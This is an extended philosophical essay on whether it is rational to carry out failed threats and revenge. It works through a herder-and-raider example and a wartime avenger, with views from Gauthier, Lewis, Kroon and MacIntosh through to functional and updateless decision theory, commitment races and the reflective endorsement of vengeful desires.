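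But a person tied to a couch has no choice to make at eight o'clock. Kavka could agree that giving up the choice is worth a million dollars and still say that anyone who has the choice should not drink from the glass. The couch example shows how valuable it would be to bind oneself by a mere decision, but not that a decision can do this.

### Gauthier's argument of 1984

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier had defended carrying out failed threats as well. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning, which comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

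1. Forming the intention to retaliate maximizes expected utility, so it is rational to form it. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.)
2. If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out, provided nothing has changed that the person didn't foresee.
3. So it is rational to retaliate when the threat fails, because she knew that it might.

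This is policy-level reasoning, which updateless and functional decision theory later developed in other ways.

Forming the intention maximizes expected utility only in some cases. Suppose the raider is certain to come if the herder makes no threat, and that a sincere threat keeps him away with probability q. Her average loss is then 14(1 − q) if she makes the threat and 10 if she doesn't, so she should threaten him whenever q is above 2/7. If he couldn't see through a bluff, bluffing would reduce her average loss further, to 10(1 − q).

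In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) lists other ways to avoid the puzzle. She might make retaliation automatic, let the raider fear her uncontrolled rage, or leave him unsure what she will do. A threat might also damage a relationship she values. If any of these makes it a bad idea to form the intention, the puzzle doesn't arise. But there could be cases where nothing else would work, and in those the first premise seems true.

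Even then, the herder has to be able to form the intention to retaliate, which Kavka denied a rational person could do. Gauthier reversed Kavka's reasoning. He accepted that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. But he thought the herder can rationally intend to retaliate, since having that intention serves her best, and he concluded that retaliating must be rational too.

MacIntosh first replies that this resembles arguing that something is true because it would be useful if it were. One could just as well start from the fact that striking loses her 4 and gains her nothing, and conclude that she can't rationally intend to strike. He grants that usefulness may affect whether an act is rational, though it doesn't affect whether a belief is true. But even if intending to strike is useful only because it would lead her to strike, it doesn't follow that striking is useful.

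MacIntosh reports an objection from the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who used Gauthier's own test against the link between intention and act. Before the raid, the herder benefits most from being disposed to retaliate, but afterward she benefits most from being disposed to let the matter drop. If rational acts come from useful dispositions, she should change her disposition and stay at home. The raider can work this out too, so the threat no longer deters him.

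Gauthier replied that the threatener already took the possibility of failure into account when she made the threat, so she would be counting it twice if she calculated again. But MacIntosh points out that the threat might still have succeeded when she made it, and now it has failed. She could avoid recalculating if her disposition were impossible to revise, like a doomsday machine inside her head. It might be rational to install such a machine. But if it later moved her arm against her wishes, she would hardly have chosen to strike, and Gauthier wanted to show that striking is a rational choice.

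### Judging the threat and the retaliation separately

Gauthier called it inconsistent to accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. Lewis thinks it can be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts. Unfortunately, if deterrence fails, forming the intention may cause the retaliation.

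In a footnote, Lewis considers an objection to his own view. To form the intention to strike, the herder has to create something in herself that would move her to do it, not just say "I shall" in a determined tone. This would be a desire, and striking would satisfy it, so striking seems rational after all. Lewis replies that if the new desire doesn't fit with her other desires, striking is rational only in the minimal sense that she is doing something she wants to do, even though it doesn't best serve all her desires taken together.

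He applies the same approach to people. Suppose that the crews of American nuclear missiles had to form a real intention to retaliate in order to protect their country. They would be its benefactors, and they would also be ready to kill huge numbers of people for no purpose except vengeance. Lewis sees no need for a single verdict on such a man, who "does right and would do wrong". (He didn't believe that actual nuclear deterrence worked this way.)

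Lewis wouldn't despise the crews just for being vengeful. He doubts that someone could love his country without being at all inclined to harm its enemies, and thinks that, at least in people like us, vengefulness and loyalty come together. He objects to nuclear vengeance because it would fall mostly on people whom the enemy's rulers had also oppressed. The woman's revenge on the commander would fall on the person responsible, and she may not be able to separate it from her love for her brother. Even so, on his view, a vow to take revenge doesn't by itself make the revenge right.

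Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that the later act is still irrational. Gauthier discusses an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. The objector holds that someone who needs to make a sincere commitment should convince herself that she will have good reason to keep it. She will be better off for holding this false belief, just as a sick man might benefit from believing that he will recover, whatever his chances.

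Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. A belief is true or false however the believer arrived at it, but Gauthier thinks no similar standard applies to single acts. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, and an act is rational if that way of deliberating supports it. He admits that the objector's position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when another account would not. But Parfit could accept that rational people sometimes do worse than others, since a scholar who pays people to be irrational can leave anyone worse off for being rational.

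Kavka thought that a rational and good person would have to corrupt himself before he could make such a threat. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, disagrees, although he accepts that carrying out the threat would be irrational. He argues that a person can be fully rational now even if some terrible event would make her act irrationally, just as a glass is fragile even if it wouldn't break under some very unusual conditions. He imagines Smith, who would become psychotic if anyone did a certain thing to her. Because this frightens people off, she sensibly turns down a cure.

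Smith doesn't intend her psychotic behaviour, so Kroon also needs to explain how a rational person could intend to retaliate. He says that she imagines the attack and becomes angry. While imagining it, she cares more about revenge than about her own interests, and decides that she would strike back. Her anger comes from her attachment to what the attacker would destroy, so the decision is her own. Her enemies know that people react this way. She can then make the threat more believable by keeping weapons ready and avoiding long reviews that would make them harder to use.

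If she were still fully rational when the attack came, she would choose not to retaliate. The threat therefore works only because the attack might leave her less than fully rational, which is the fragility in Kroon's title. He admits that people often misjudge how they would act. Someone watching a violent film may wrongly feel sure that he would fight back. The United States had a similar difficulty in deterring an attack on Western Europe, because its leaders might not have felt vengeful enough about an attack on another country.

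Kroon's explanation fits a herder who has just found her goats gone better than it fits the woman with the commander in her cell. If he is right, a threat is more believable when the person making it would have little time to think before carrying it out, but an idealized person has unlimited time to think.

### Why Gauthier gave up the argument

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that his earlier argument overlooked what a person learns when her threat fails. The herder knew that the raider might ignore her, but she made the threat because she believed it was her best course of action. She now knows that it wasn't, and if she strikes anyway, she ignores what she has learned.

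He therefore proposed a stricter test, under which carrying out a commitment must leave the person better off than if she had never made it. Most promises pass. In an example Gauthier adapts from David Hume, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. One offers to help with his neighbour's harvest later if the neighbour helps with his now. He will then sell his farm and move to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect. Suppose the neighbour's help is worth 10 to him and returning it loses him 4. The table compares his promise with the toxin puzzle and the herder's threat.

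| Commitment | Result if never made | Result if carried out | Result if abandoned at the last moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's promise, after the neighbour has helped | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Intention to drink the toxin, after the scholar has paid | No money | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| Herder's threat, after the raid | −10 | −14 | −10 |

Gauthier says that the farmer should keep his promise because, although he would do best to break it, keeping it still leaves him 6 better off than if he had never made it. The person who drinks the toxin also ends up better off. But Gauthier concludes that the herder shouldn't strike, because she would lose 14 by striking and would have lost only 10 if she had never threatened the raider. If she knows beforehand that she shouldn't strike, she can't sincerely make the threat.

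This test also rules out some useful promises. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer will end up with 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing, for an average of 6.4. The neighbour gets 9 if he doesn't help, 10 if he helps and the farmer returns the help, and nothing if he helps and the farmer doesn't return it. The neighbour would refuse a promise to return the help only if the farmer is lucky, because he could expect an average of only 8. He would accept an unconditional promise, but the farmer can't sincerely make one, because if he was unlucky, keeping it would leave him with nothing instead of the 5 he would have had without it.

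### Threats that belong to a policy

Gauthier partly solves this problem by letting people commit to policies. Suppose that without threats, raiders would rob the herder in each of ten seasons, and she would lose 100. She adopts a policy of threatening every raider and striking any who ignores the threat. Only one raider ignores it. If she strikes him, she will have lost 14 in total, far less than she would have lost without the policy, so Gauthier says she should strike.

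Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the strike will deter anyone else. If the raid comes in the tenth season, just before she leaves the valley for good, she should still strike, because of what the policy has already saved her. By the same reasoning, Selten's chain store would have a reason to fight in the twentieth town if its policy of fighting had kept enough rivals out of the other towns.

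But she would lose only 10 over the ten seasons, instead of 14, if she let this one raider go. Gauthier answers that letting him go is incompatible with the policy that brought her the benefits. Whether she should retaliate then depends on how she formed her intentions. Another herder might have made ten separate threats instead of adopting one policy, with the same results, and also be facing her only raid. On Gauthier's account, this second herder should stay at home, although both herders have the same history and the same choice.

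Even as part of a policy, some threats are too destructive to carry out. Suppose that the herder threatens to poison the valley's only well, which would lose her another 500, and that the chance of a raider ignoring the threat is only 1 in 100. She would lose 5.1 a season on average if she made the threat and 10 if she didn't, so it seems worth making. But if a raider ignored it and she poisoned the well, she would lose at least 510, whereas ten seasons of raids would lose her only 100.

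Gauthier calls this an "apocalyptic threat". A rational person wouldn't carry it out, so she can't sincerely make it, even if it is almost certain to work and nothing else would protect her. He accepts this limit on what rational people can do. He also suspects that threats may be useful only against people who aren't fully rational, since a rational victim might adopt a policy of never giving in.

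### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's new test doesn't even support keeping promises. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer can reconsider his intentions. His aims haven't changed, and intending to cheat now serves them better than intending to help. MacIntosh calls this the "reversion problem". He thinks it affects both of Gauthier's theories, because both evaluate intentions by the same desires before and after the other person acts.

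MacIntosh's solution is for the person to change her desires. Before the raid, the herder cares only about her goods, and the best way to protect them is to start wanting revenge on any raider who ignores her threat, so he thinks she should. If the raider comes anyway, she strikes because she wants to. She has no reason to go back to her old desires, because then she wouldn't get the revenge she now wants.

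She would then behave exactly like the angry herder, but she would have acquired her desire by reasoning instead of inheriting it. MacIntosh adds that the new desire gives her no reason to strike if she discovers that her threat could never have made a raid less likely, perhaps because the raider was deaf.

MacIntosh thinks a fully rational person's desires would change in this way automatically, just as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence, though someone less rational might need a hypnotist or a pill. He compares this to how children come to care about fairness. Small children want food and approval, and can't easily hide their desires from their parents. They get more of both if they really care about fairness, so they come to care about it, and they still do as adults.

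The comparison with belief is doubtful. Evidence changes a belief by showing that it is probably true or false. The herder has learned only that wanting revenge would be useful, and people can't usually start wanting something just because the desire would be useful. If they could, the toxin puzzle would be easy, since anyone could decide to want to drink the toxin. The story about children shows that rewards can gradually change what someone cares about, but it doesn't show that reasoning alone can do it.

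MacIntosh's main argument is that theories forbidding such changes contradict themselves. Suppose the herder can protect her goods only by taking a pill that would make her want revenge. If a theory requires her to serve her aims, it requires her to take the pill. If it also forbids her to do anything that would give her an irrational intention, it forbids her to take it. MacIntosh concludes that rational people must be able to change their aims.

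Lewis and Parfit can avoid the contradiction more simply by denying that it is always irrational to give oneself an irrational intention. They can tell her to take the pill and still call the later strike a mistake by the standard of her original aims. MacIntosh would reply that those aims are no longer hers. But if she still cares about her goods as well, she still faces Lewis's question of whether the desire for revenge fits with everything else she wants.

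### The avenger after the wrong

Suppose that before the war, the woman sincerely vowed to punish anyone who killed a member of her family. She hoped to protect them and had no wish to hurt anybody. The commander knew about the vow and had her brother killed anyway. He is now harmless, nobody will ever learn what she does with him, and she would rather go home than spend years guarding a prisoner.

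On Lewis's view, she was right to make the vow if it was the best way to protect her family, but she should now let the commander go. Kavka would add that if she had to make herself vengeful to mean the vow, she no longer needs to stay vengeful unless it still protects someone. If she acted on Parfit's view and convinced herself that she would have a reason to punish the commander, her belief was useful but false, and full information would correct it. Kroon would expect her to feel the anger she foresaw, but would think it irrational to act on it.

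According to Gauthier's 1984 argument, she should punish the commander, provided the vow was worth the risk when she made it and nothing has gone wrong except the failure she allowed for. His later test depends on what the vow achieved. If it was a single threat aimed at the commander, it failed, and she should let him go. If it was part of a policy that kept her sisters alive through ten years of war, she should punish him, as long as the harm to her doesn't exceed what she has gained from the policy.

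MacIntosh would expect her desires to have changed already. If she was fully rational when she made the vow, she came to want revenge on anyone who defied it, so she now wants to punish the commander and has a reason to do it. If she has no such desire, he would say that she wasn't fully rational or that the vow was never worth making.

A woman who already wanted the commander to suffer for its own sake doesn't need any of these arguments. Punishing him gets her what she wants, so it isn't irrational under a theory that covers only how people achieve their aims, unless it gets in the way of something she wants more. Kroon mentions theories of rationality that also set standards for the aims themselves, and on some of these a rational person couldn't want senseless, destructive revenge.

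## Decision theories that choose policies instead of acts

Gauthier eventually allowed the herder to strike back only if her policy of threatening raiders had already saved her more than she would lose by striking. Three other theories drop this requirement. Under each, she chooses the policy for responding to raids that does best overall, judged from before she knew whether a raid would come, and follows it even in the season when it makes her poorer.

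The philosopher Edward McClennen defended one such theory, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted it with "sophisticated" choice, in which a person discards any plan she predicts she won't want to carry out when the time comes. A sophisticated herder expects to prefer staying at home after a raid, so she drops the plan to retaliate, and the raider robs her. A resolute herder adopts the plan because it protects her best. If a raid comes anyway, she retaliates, even though she would have stayed at home if she had made no plan.

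She therefore acts against what she would now prefer, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can do that. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys the arguments that she can. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a settled question. This may help defend a herder who sets out at dawn with her mind made up, but not an idealized person, who has unlimited time to reconsider everything. Other arguments, like Gauthier's, assess her way of deliberating instead of the single act.

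### Choosing a response to every case at once

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory. He imagined a program that must choose an output for each input it receives. Someone else may run a copy of the program or predict what it would do, so its answer to an input can matter even where it never receives that input. Dai's program picks the answer with the best results across all the ways the world might be, weighted by how likely each seemed before the input arrived. It is "updateless" because it still counts possibilities that its input has ruled out.

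Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $100. You gain nothing by paying now. But if the predictor never errs, people who would pay gain $4,950 per toss on average, so Dai's program pays. Being willing to pay can be worthwhile even if the predictor is poor, because it loses only $50 per toss on average. It just has to raise the chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

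After a raid, the herder is like someone whose coin has landed heads. Striking back gains her nothing now, but a raider who expected her to strike back would probably have stayed away.

In a later version of the theory, the program chooses a whole policy, meaning a response to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*),

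where *E* is a possible history of the world, M(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the program follows *f*, and U(*E*) is how good it is. The program finds the policy with the highest total and then looks up the response to the input it has received. The herder has four policies to choose from. The table shows what she loses under each if the raider can read her perfectly.

| Policy | What the raider does | Her loss |
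|---|---|---|
| Strike him only if he raids | Stays at home | 0 |
| Never strike him | Raids | 10 |
| Strike him whatever he does | Raids | 14 |
| Strike him only if he stays at home | Raids | 10 |

Functional decision theory gives the same answer here on the basis of her reasoning. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare a person and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because both compute the same sum. If both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and repainting one wouldn't change the other. A good predictor works out what the person's reasoning would lead her to do, so his forecast and her act both depend on what that reasoning yields. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

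When a causal decision theorist imagines acting differently, she changes the act and its effects but not the earlier forecast of what she would do. A functional decision theorist changes the forecast too. To do so, she has to imagine her reasoning yielding a different result from the one it does yield, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they regard this as the theory's main drawback.

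Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with a case from Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She detects lies 99% of the time. Once in town, the man would gain nothing by paying. If he reasons act by act, he knows in advance that he won't pay, so he can't honestly promise to, and she probably leaves him to die. He would have wanted to bind himself to pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that he should act as if he had. They add that a correct theory should endorse its own use, but an act-by-act reasoner who expects to meet such drivers would want to start reasoning differently.

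By Gauthier's later test, the man should also pay, because paying still leaves him better off than if he had never promised. The herder's single threat fails that test, but a functional decision theorist treats the two cases alike.

### The herder after the raid

Suppose the raider, who reads the herder correctly nine times in ten, has misread her and taken her goods. If she reasons act by act, she stays at home, because striking would raise her loss from 10 to 14. If she reasons about policies, she strikes, because herders who strike lose 1.4 on average and those who don't lose 9. She does this even though she knows that this raider made a mistake and that the strike will bring nothing back.

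This is the same calculation that determined which herders did better in the evolutionary example, with the same threshold of about 58% accuracy. Natural selection also favours the disposition with the better average result, whether or not a single act of revenge was worthwhile. But selection depends on what happens to avengers over many generations, while the herder has to rely on what she believed before the raid. If she wrongly believed that raiders could tell whether she would take revenge, she will follow a policy that doesn't protect her.

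### Deterrence by a correct forecast

Punishment can deter by example, as when a raider sees the herder burn another man's barn and decides to leave her alone. A raider may also leave her alone without having seen her punish anyone, because he understands her well enough to know what she would do. This is subjunctive deterrence, in which the offender holds back because he correctly predicts how the victim would respond, not because of any effect of the punishment itself. If a government announced that it would no longer punish tax evasion, its past imprisonment of evaders would stop deterring people, because they would now expect a different response.

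Subjunctive deterrence can work without anyone being punished, but it requires the raider to predict correctly that the herder would strike back. If he stays away because he wrongly thinks she would, she has deterred him by a bluff and has no policy of revenge to keep.

The raider doesn't need an unusual decision theory to be deterred, since he expects his raid to cause the strike. The herder has the harder problem, because he has already made his forecast by the time she has to act. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* describes a company whose employees face a similar problem. On Monday the company predicts which employees would steal on Friday, and fires them. An employee alone in the vault on Friday would know that the company won't fire her whatever she does, so she would have no selfish reason not to steal. The predictors foresee this and fire her on Monday. To keep her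 job, she has to stop wanting to steal or make sure she never gets the chance.

The herder has similar options. Her anger can make her want to strike, or she can hand the decision to someone who will. The paper notes that on the theories of McClennen, Gauthier, and Yudkowsky and Soares, such predictions could deter rational people even if they don't change their desires or bind themselves. If that is right, reasoning alone can lead the herder to strike, as her anger does.

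### When policy-level reasoning supports retaliation

Even someone who accepts these theories has reason to retaliate only under four conditions.

First, the offender must have been able to predict the response. In the herder's case, the offender has to be right more than 58% of the time. A traveller who knows nothing about the herder can't be deterred by what she would do.

Second, the prediction must have affected his choice. Some raiders are too drunk or too hungry to care what she will do. If she can't tell these raiders from the others, and the others predict her correctly nine times in ten, striking every raider is still the better policy as long as fewer than about 65% of would-be raiders would have come regardless. If she can tell them apart, she does better to let them go, because each strike would lose her 4. This exception weakens her protection only if sober raiders expect it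 and can pretend to be drunk.

Third, the policy must have been worth adopting beforehand, given everything it might lead to. If the raider is sure to answer her revenge, a raid followed by her revenge and his reply leaves her 39 poorer. A policy of striking back is then better than letting raids pass only if he judges her policy correctly more than about 80% of the time.

Finally, the policy is justified only if no less destructive response would deter as well. Gauthier thought a rational person couldn't carry out the threat to poison the valley's only well, although making it would cut the herder's average loss from 10 a season to 5.1. On a policy-level theory, she should carry it out if no other threat would work. But if threatening an ordinary strike would also deter 99 raiders in 100, her average loss would fall to 0.14 with that threat, so she has no reason to adopt the more destructive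 policy. If poisoning the well would also kill neighbours she cares about, she has to count their deaths as part of the loss.

### An avenger with no enemies left

Suppose the commander is the woman's last enemy and nobody will ever learn what she does with him. No policy would protect her from now on, because there is nobody left to deter. But under a policy-level theory she also has to consider the past. If the commander foresaw, before he had her brother killed, how she would treat him, and this could have stopped him, she may still have a reason to punish him. It doesn't matter that he is the last, just as it doesn't matter to the herder that a raid comes in her final season.

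A functional decision theorist doesn't need to have made a vow. She asks what her reasoning leads to, and the commander could have predicted that even if she had never thought about revenge. This removes an oddity in Gauthier's theory, under which two herders with the same history could differ in whether they should strike.

The staged films are a weaker alternative to real punishment here than they seemed. They deter onlookers who believe them, but they would not have deterred a commander who understood her perfectly, because he would have foreseen that she would fake his punishment on film and then send him to live comfortably abroad.

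Still, her case probably does not meet the conditions. The commander may never have thought about his victim's sister, or may have thought she could do nothing to him. If he foresaw that she would raise an army, destroy his and imprison him, and he went ahead anyway, the prospect of harsher treatment in prison might not have deterred him either. In that case, she would have no policy-level reason to treat him more harshly.

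### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, used a case in which there is also nobody left to influence, because you are the last person in the universe. You must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

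Under functional decision theory, you take the left box and burn. People who would do so almost never find a bomb there, so they nearly always save $100. MacAskill thinks taking the left box is plainly wrong. His principle of "Guaranteed Payoffs" is that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the best result. The herder also breaks this principle if she strikes knowing that she will be 14 poorer if she does and 10 poorer if she doesn't.

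Abram Demski replied that the case itself implies that things could have turned out differently. He thinks we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the ways someone might come to face the boxes, weighted by their probabilities before the prediction. By that standard, taking the left box is the best policy. MacAskill doesn't see why a person should care how she would have done in situations she knows she isn't in.

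Another commenter observed that the answer depends on what the predictor imagined. If she imagined you looking at two harmless boxes, she never predicted what you would do in front of a bomb, and even an updateless reasoner can take the right box. Similarly, the commander may have imagined how the woman would treat a defeated enemy who could still lead men, but not one whom a stroke had left helpless. If so, she could spare him because of his stroke without having made his crime any more attractive to him.

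MacAskill also points out that people can predict someone's choice without reproducing her reasoning. In his example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. A raider might likewise judge the herder by her clan or her scowl. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, her decision and his forecast would then be correlated without sharing the same reasoning, so she should let him go. Since real offenders know their victims mostly by reputation and appearance, the theory may support revenge much less often than the herder example suggests. MacAskill adds that it's often unclear whether two physical processes follow the same reasoning, so the theory may give no definite answer.

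He instead judges dispositions and acts separately. It may be best for the herder to be someone who retaliates, even though retaliating is still a mistake. Lewis took much the same view of the missile crews. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly argues that people who end up richer have not necessarily chosen more rationally, since a predictor can reward an irrational choice. Levinstein and Soares nonetheless defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), which appeared in a leading philosophy journal.

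*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues against the theory partly by imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes it. A reply on LessWrong, a forum where the theory has many supporters, objects that someone could invent a punishment for believing any theory. Supporters claim only that functional decision theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what a person does and not on how she decides. But this restriction doesn't answer the bomb case, where the predictor considers only which box a person takes.

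*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests a compromise. It treats the unusual recommendations as ways of "cooperating with your past self" instead of as a rival account of rational choice. On this view, the herder might retaliate out of loyalty to the person she was before the raid, who needed the raider to expect it. One reader objected that supporters shouldn't give up the word "rational" so easily. The compromise does show that the woman with the commander has to decide whether she still cares about having been someone who would punish him, now that it can't help her. Both sides can agree that this disposition was useful, but its usefulness doesn't settle the question.

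### How severe the punishment would have to be

If an offender doubts that his victim will ever be able to punish him, only a severe punishment can deter him. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker analysed how a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of punishment. For an offender who weighs losses by their probability, a penalty deters if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the offence.

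Suppose a man can gain 10 by robbing a woman who has one chance in 1,000 of ever gaining power over him. To deter him, the penalty has to be above 10,000, which is 400 times what he would lose from the herder's strike. If he thinks there is an even chance that she would relent, it has to be above 20,000.

Even a policy this severe can benefit the avenger. Suppose that, as in the herder's case, she loses 4 for every 25 she takes from the robber. She would lose 1,600 by imposing a penalty of 10,000, but she has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to impose it, so her average loss from an undeterred robbery rises only from 10 to 11.6. The policy benefits her if it prevents more than about 14% of robberies. Reasoning about policies therefore seems to support extreme cruelty towards people who wronged someone when she was weak, precisely because she was weak.

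But a penalty deters only people who take it into account. Few people who rob a powerless stranger consider what she would do in the unlikely event that she came to rule them. If fewer than 14% of robbers would have thought about it, the policy of revenge loses her more than it saves. And if she can tell that a particular man never considered it, punishing him has no deterrent value, even as part of a policy. This is true even if he ought to have considered it, because his choice depended on what he did consider.

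This reply doesn't apply to a man who did think about her revenge and took the risk. But he might reasonably have doubted that she would spend years inflicting a punishment a thousand times as large as his gain. A very severe policy can also make other crimes more likely, since a robber who already faces the worst possible punishment can't be punished more for killing his victim. And two rivals, either of whom might have won, could both do better with a policy of mercy.

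### Deterrence and extortion

The theory that supports the herder's revenge also supports refusing to give in to threats. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the blackmailer and the victim $1,000,000 each, so the blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Someone who evaluates each act separately pays once the program is running. A functional decision theorist refuses even then, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. If the blackmailer wrongly starts the program against 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average, while paying loses $1,000. Paying would be better if her error rate were above 0.1%.

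The victim who refuses is in much the same position as the herder who strikes. Each accepts a loss she could still avoid, because her policy prevents most such losses. But if a sound reasoner ignores threats, why shouldn't the raider ignore the herder's threat?

The herder might threaten to strike the raider if he takes her goods, or the raider might threaten to strike the herder if she doesn't hand them over. If in both cases the person threatened must forgo 10 or lose 25, and the threatener would lose 4 by striking, the payoffs are the same and the difference is that the goods are hers. To call only the second threat extortion, we need a baseline for what each may expect if nobody makes threats. The raider may have a different baseline. If he believes her grandfather stole the flock from his, he will regard her threat as the extortion and may refuse on principle to give in.

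Yudkowsky's own view is far from vindictive. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* quotes a passage from his fiction in which anyone "calculating how to pessimize a utility function" is "doing it wrong". Pessimizing someone's utility function means making things as bad as possible by that person's own standards. The passage also rules out thinking about how much something would hurt a person, except to avoid it. Someone who followed this rule would never calculate a penalty of 10,000.

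The essay recommends looking for ways to repair the harm and prevent more of it, and making the offender pay for the repair. The herder would demand her goods back, plus the 4 she lost pursuing the raider. If she always catches raiders, that is enough to make raiding unprofitable. If she catches one in four, a raider who takes goods worth 10 expects to pay back only 3.5. One commenter on the essay argues that deterring rarely detected thefts requires punishing the thieves who are caught for the other thefts as well, and that most thieves couldn't pay that much. So restitution is the cheaper response that the fourth condition requires when offenders are likely to be caught and can pay, but not always otherwise.

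The essay also describes a way of resisting unfair demands without trying to hurt anyone. Suppose two people have to divide $100, and the first demands $60, but the second thinks $40 would be fair. The second accepts with a probability slightly below 40/60, or two-thirds, so the first can expect slightly less than $40 and gains nothing by demanding more than $40. Refusing does harm the first person, but only enough to make the demand unprofitable. This works even when people disagree about what is fair, though they lose some of the money whenever a demand is refused. Another commenter objected that there is no agreed standard of fairness, and that the method depends on the other person knowing it is being used.

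### Commitments that collide

If the herder has committed to striking any raider, and the raider knows it, his best choice is to stay home. But he could have committed first to raiding her no matter what she threatened. If she had known that, her best choice would have been to let him take the goods. If both commit without knowing about the other's commitment, he raids and she strikes, leaving her 14 poorer and him 15 poorer.

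*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes how this danger could drive people to commit too early. Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with AI systems, but his argument applies to anyone who chooses only by expected consequences. Such a person doesn't care whether her options are bad because of someone else's malice, so she gives in to whoever commits first. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, when it knows least about what the other wants or will do, and Kokotajlo warns that the results can be disastrous.

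People who choose policies instead of acts can still ruin each other. A herder who refuses to be robbed and a raider who refuses to be threatened may each have chosen the policy that seemed best before they knew about the other. Each then has a reason to carry out that policy even when both can see that it will ruin them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side could avoid the other's influence by making its own commitment before modelling the other. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, though he still thought his solution might keep a small conflict between commitments from escalating into a disaster. Another proposal is a waiting period before commitments become binding, during which each side can see what the other has chosen and withdraw. This would suit people who make threats calmly better than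 people who make them in anger.

Understanding each other better doesn't always make the two sides safer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it helps people cooperate but also creates new risks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Vojtech Kovarik and colleagues showing that agents who can simulate each other can cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but may also end up worse off because new threats become possible. A raider who can read the herder well enough to fear her revenge can also tell whether she would pay him to leave her alone. The same paper mentions a partial remedy by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who look for ways to restrict people's commitments that are certain to leave nobody worse off.

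## Whether a desire for revenge survives full information and reflection

Even if no policy gives the woman a reason to punish the commander, she may want to punish him for its own sake. Whether she would still want this after ideal reflection depends partly on what ideal reflection involves.

Reflection could correct at least three beliefs that people who want revenge often hold: that revenge will satisfy them, that it will still deter someone, and that their enemy freely chose to do what he did.

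### Making the facts vivid

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this therapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at moments when they might affect the desire. Nobody lectures her, rewards her for changing or uses prestige to persuade her. Brandt thought that many desires began with a false belief or an untypical experience and would fade under this treatment. For instance, someone who has avoided all dogs since one bit him might stop avoiding them if he often pictured how most dogs behave.

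If the woman expects revenge to bring her peace, she would have to picture both the punishment and the months after it. If she thinks harsh treatment will keep her safe, she would have to picture how helpless the commander now is. These facts would weaken a desire for revenge as a way to get relief or safety, but not a wish to see him suffer for its own sake.

Facts about how he came to give the order might affect her more. Suppose a militia abducted him when he was nine and taught him to kill. Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, argues that nobody is the ultimate author of his own actions, because genes, upbringing and circumstances are matters of luck. He concludes that nobody deserves to suffer just for having done wrong. According to *Against Retribution*, people's retributive rage diminishes when they understand what shaped an offender. It also reports that the legal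 philosopher Michael Moore accepts that human behaviour has natural causes but still dismisses such sympathy for offenders as a "moral hallucination".

Caruso's own account of the psychology of revenge suggests that the desire might outlast the belief in free will. He thinks that the urge to strike back, which we share with other animals, creates a need to believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If he is right, giving up that belief may remove the woman's justification for revenge but leave her desire for it.

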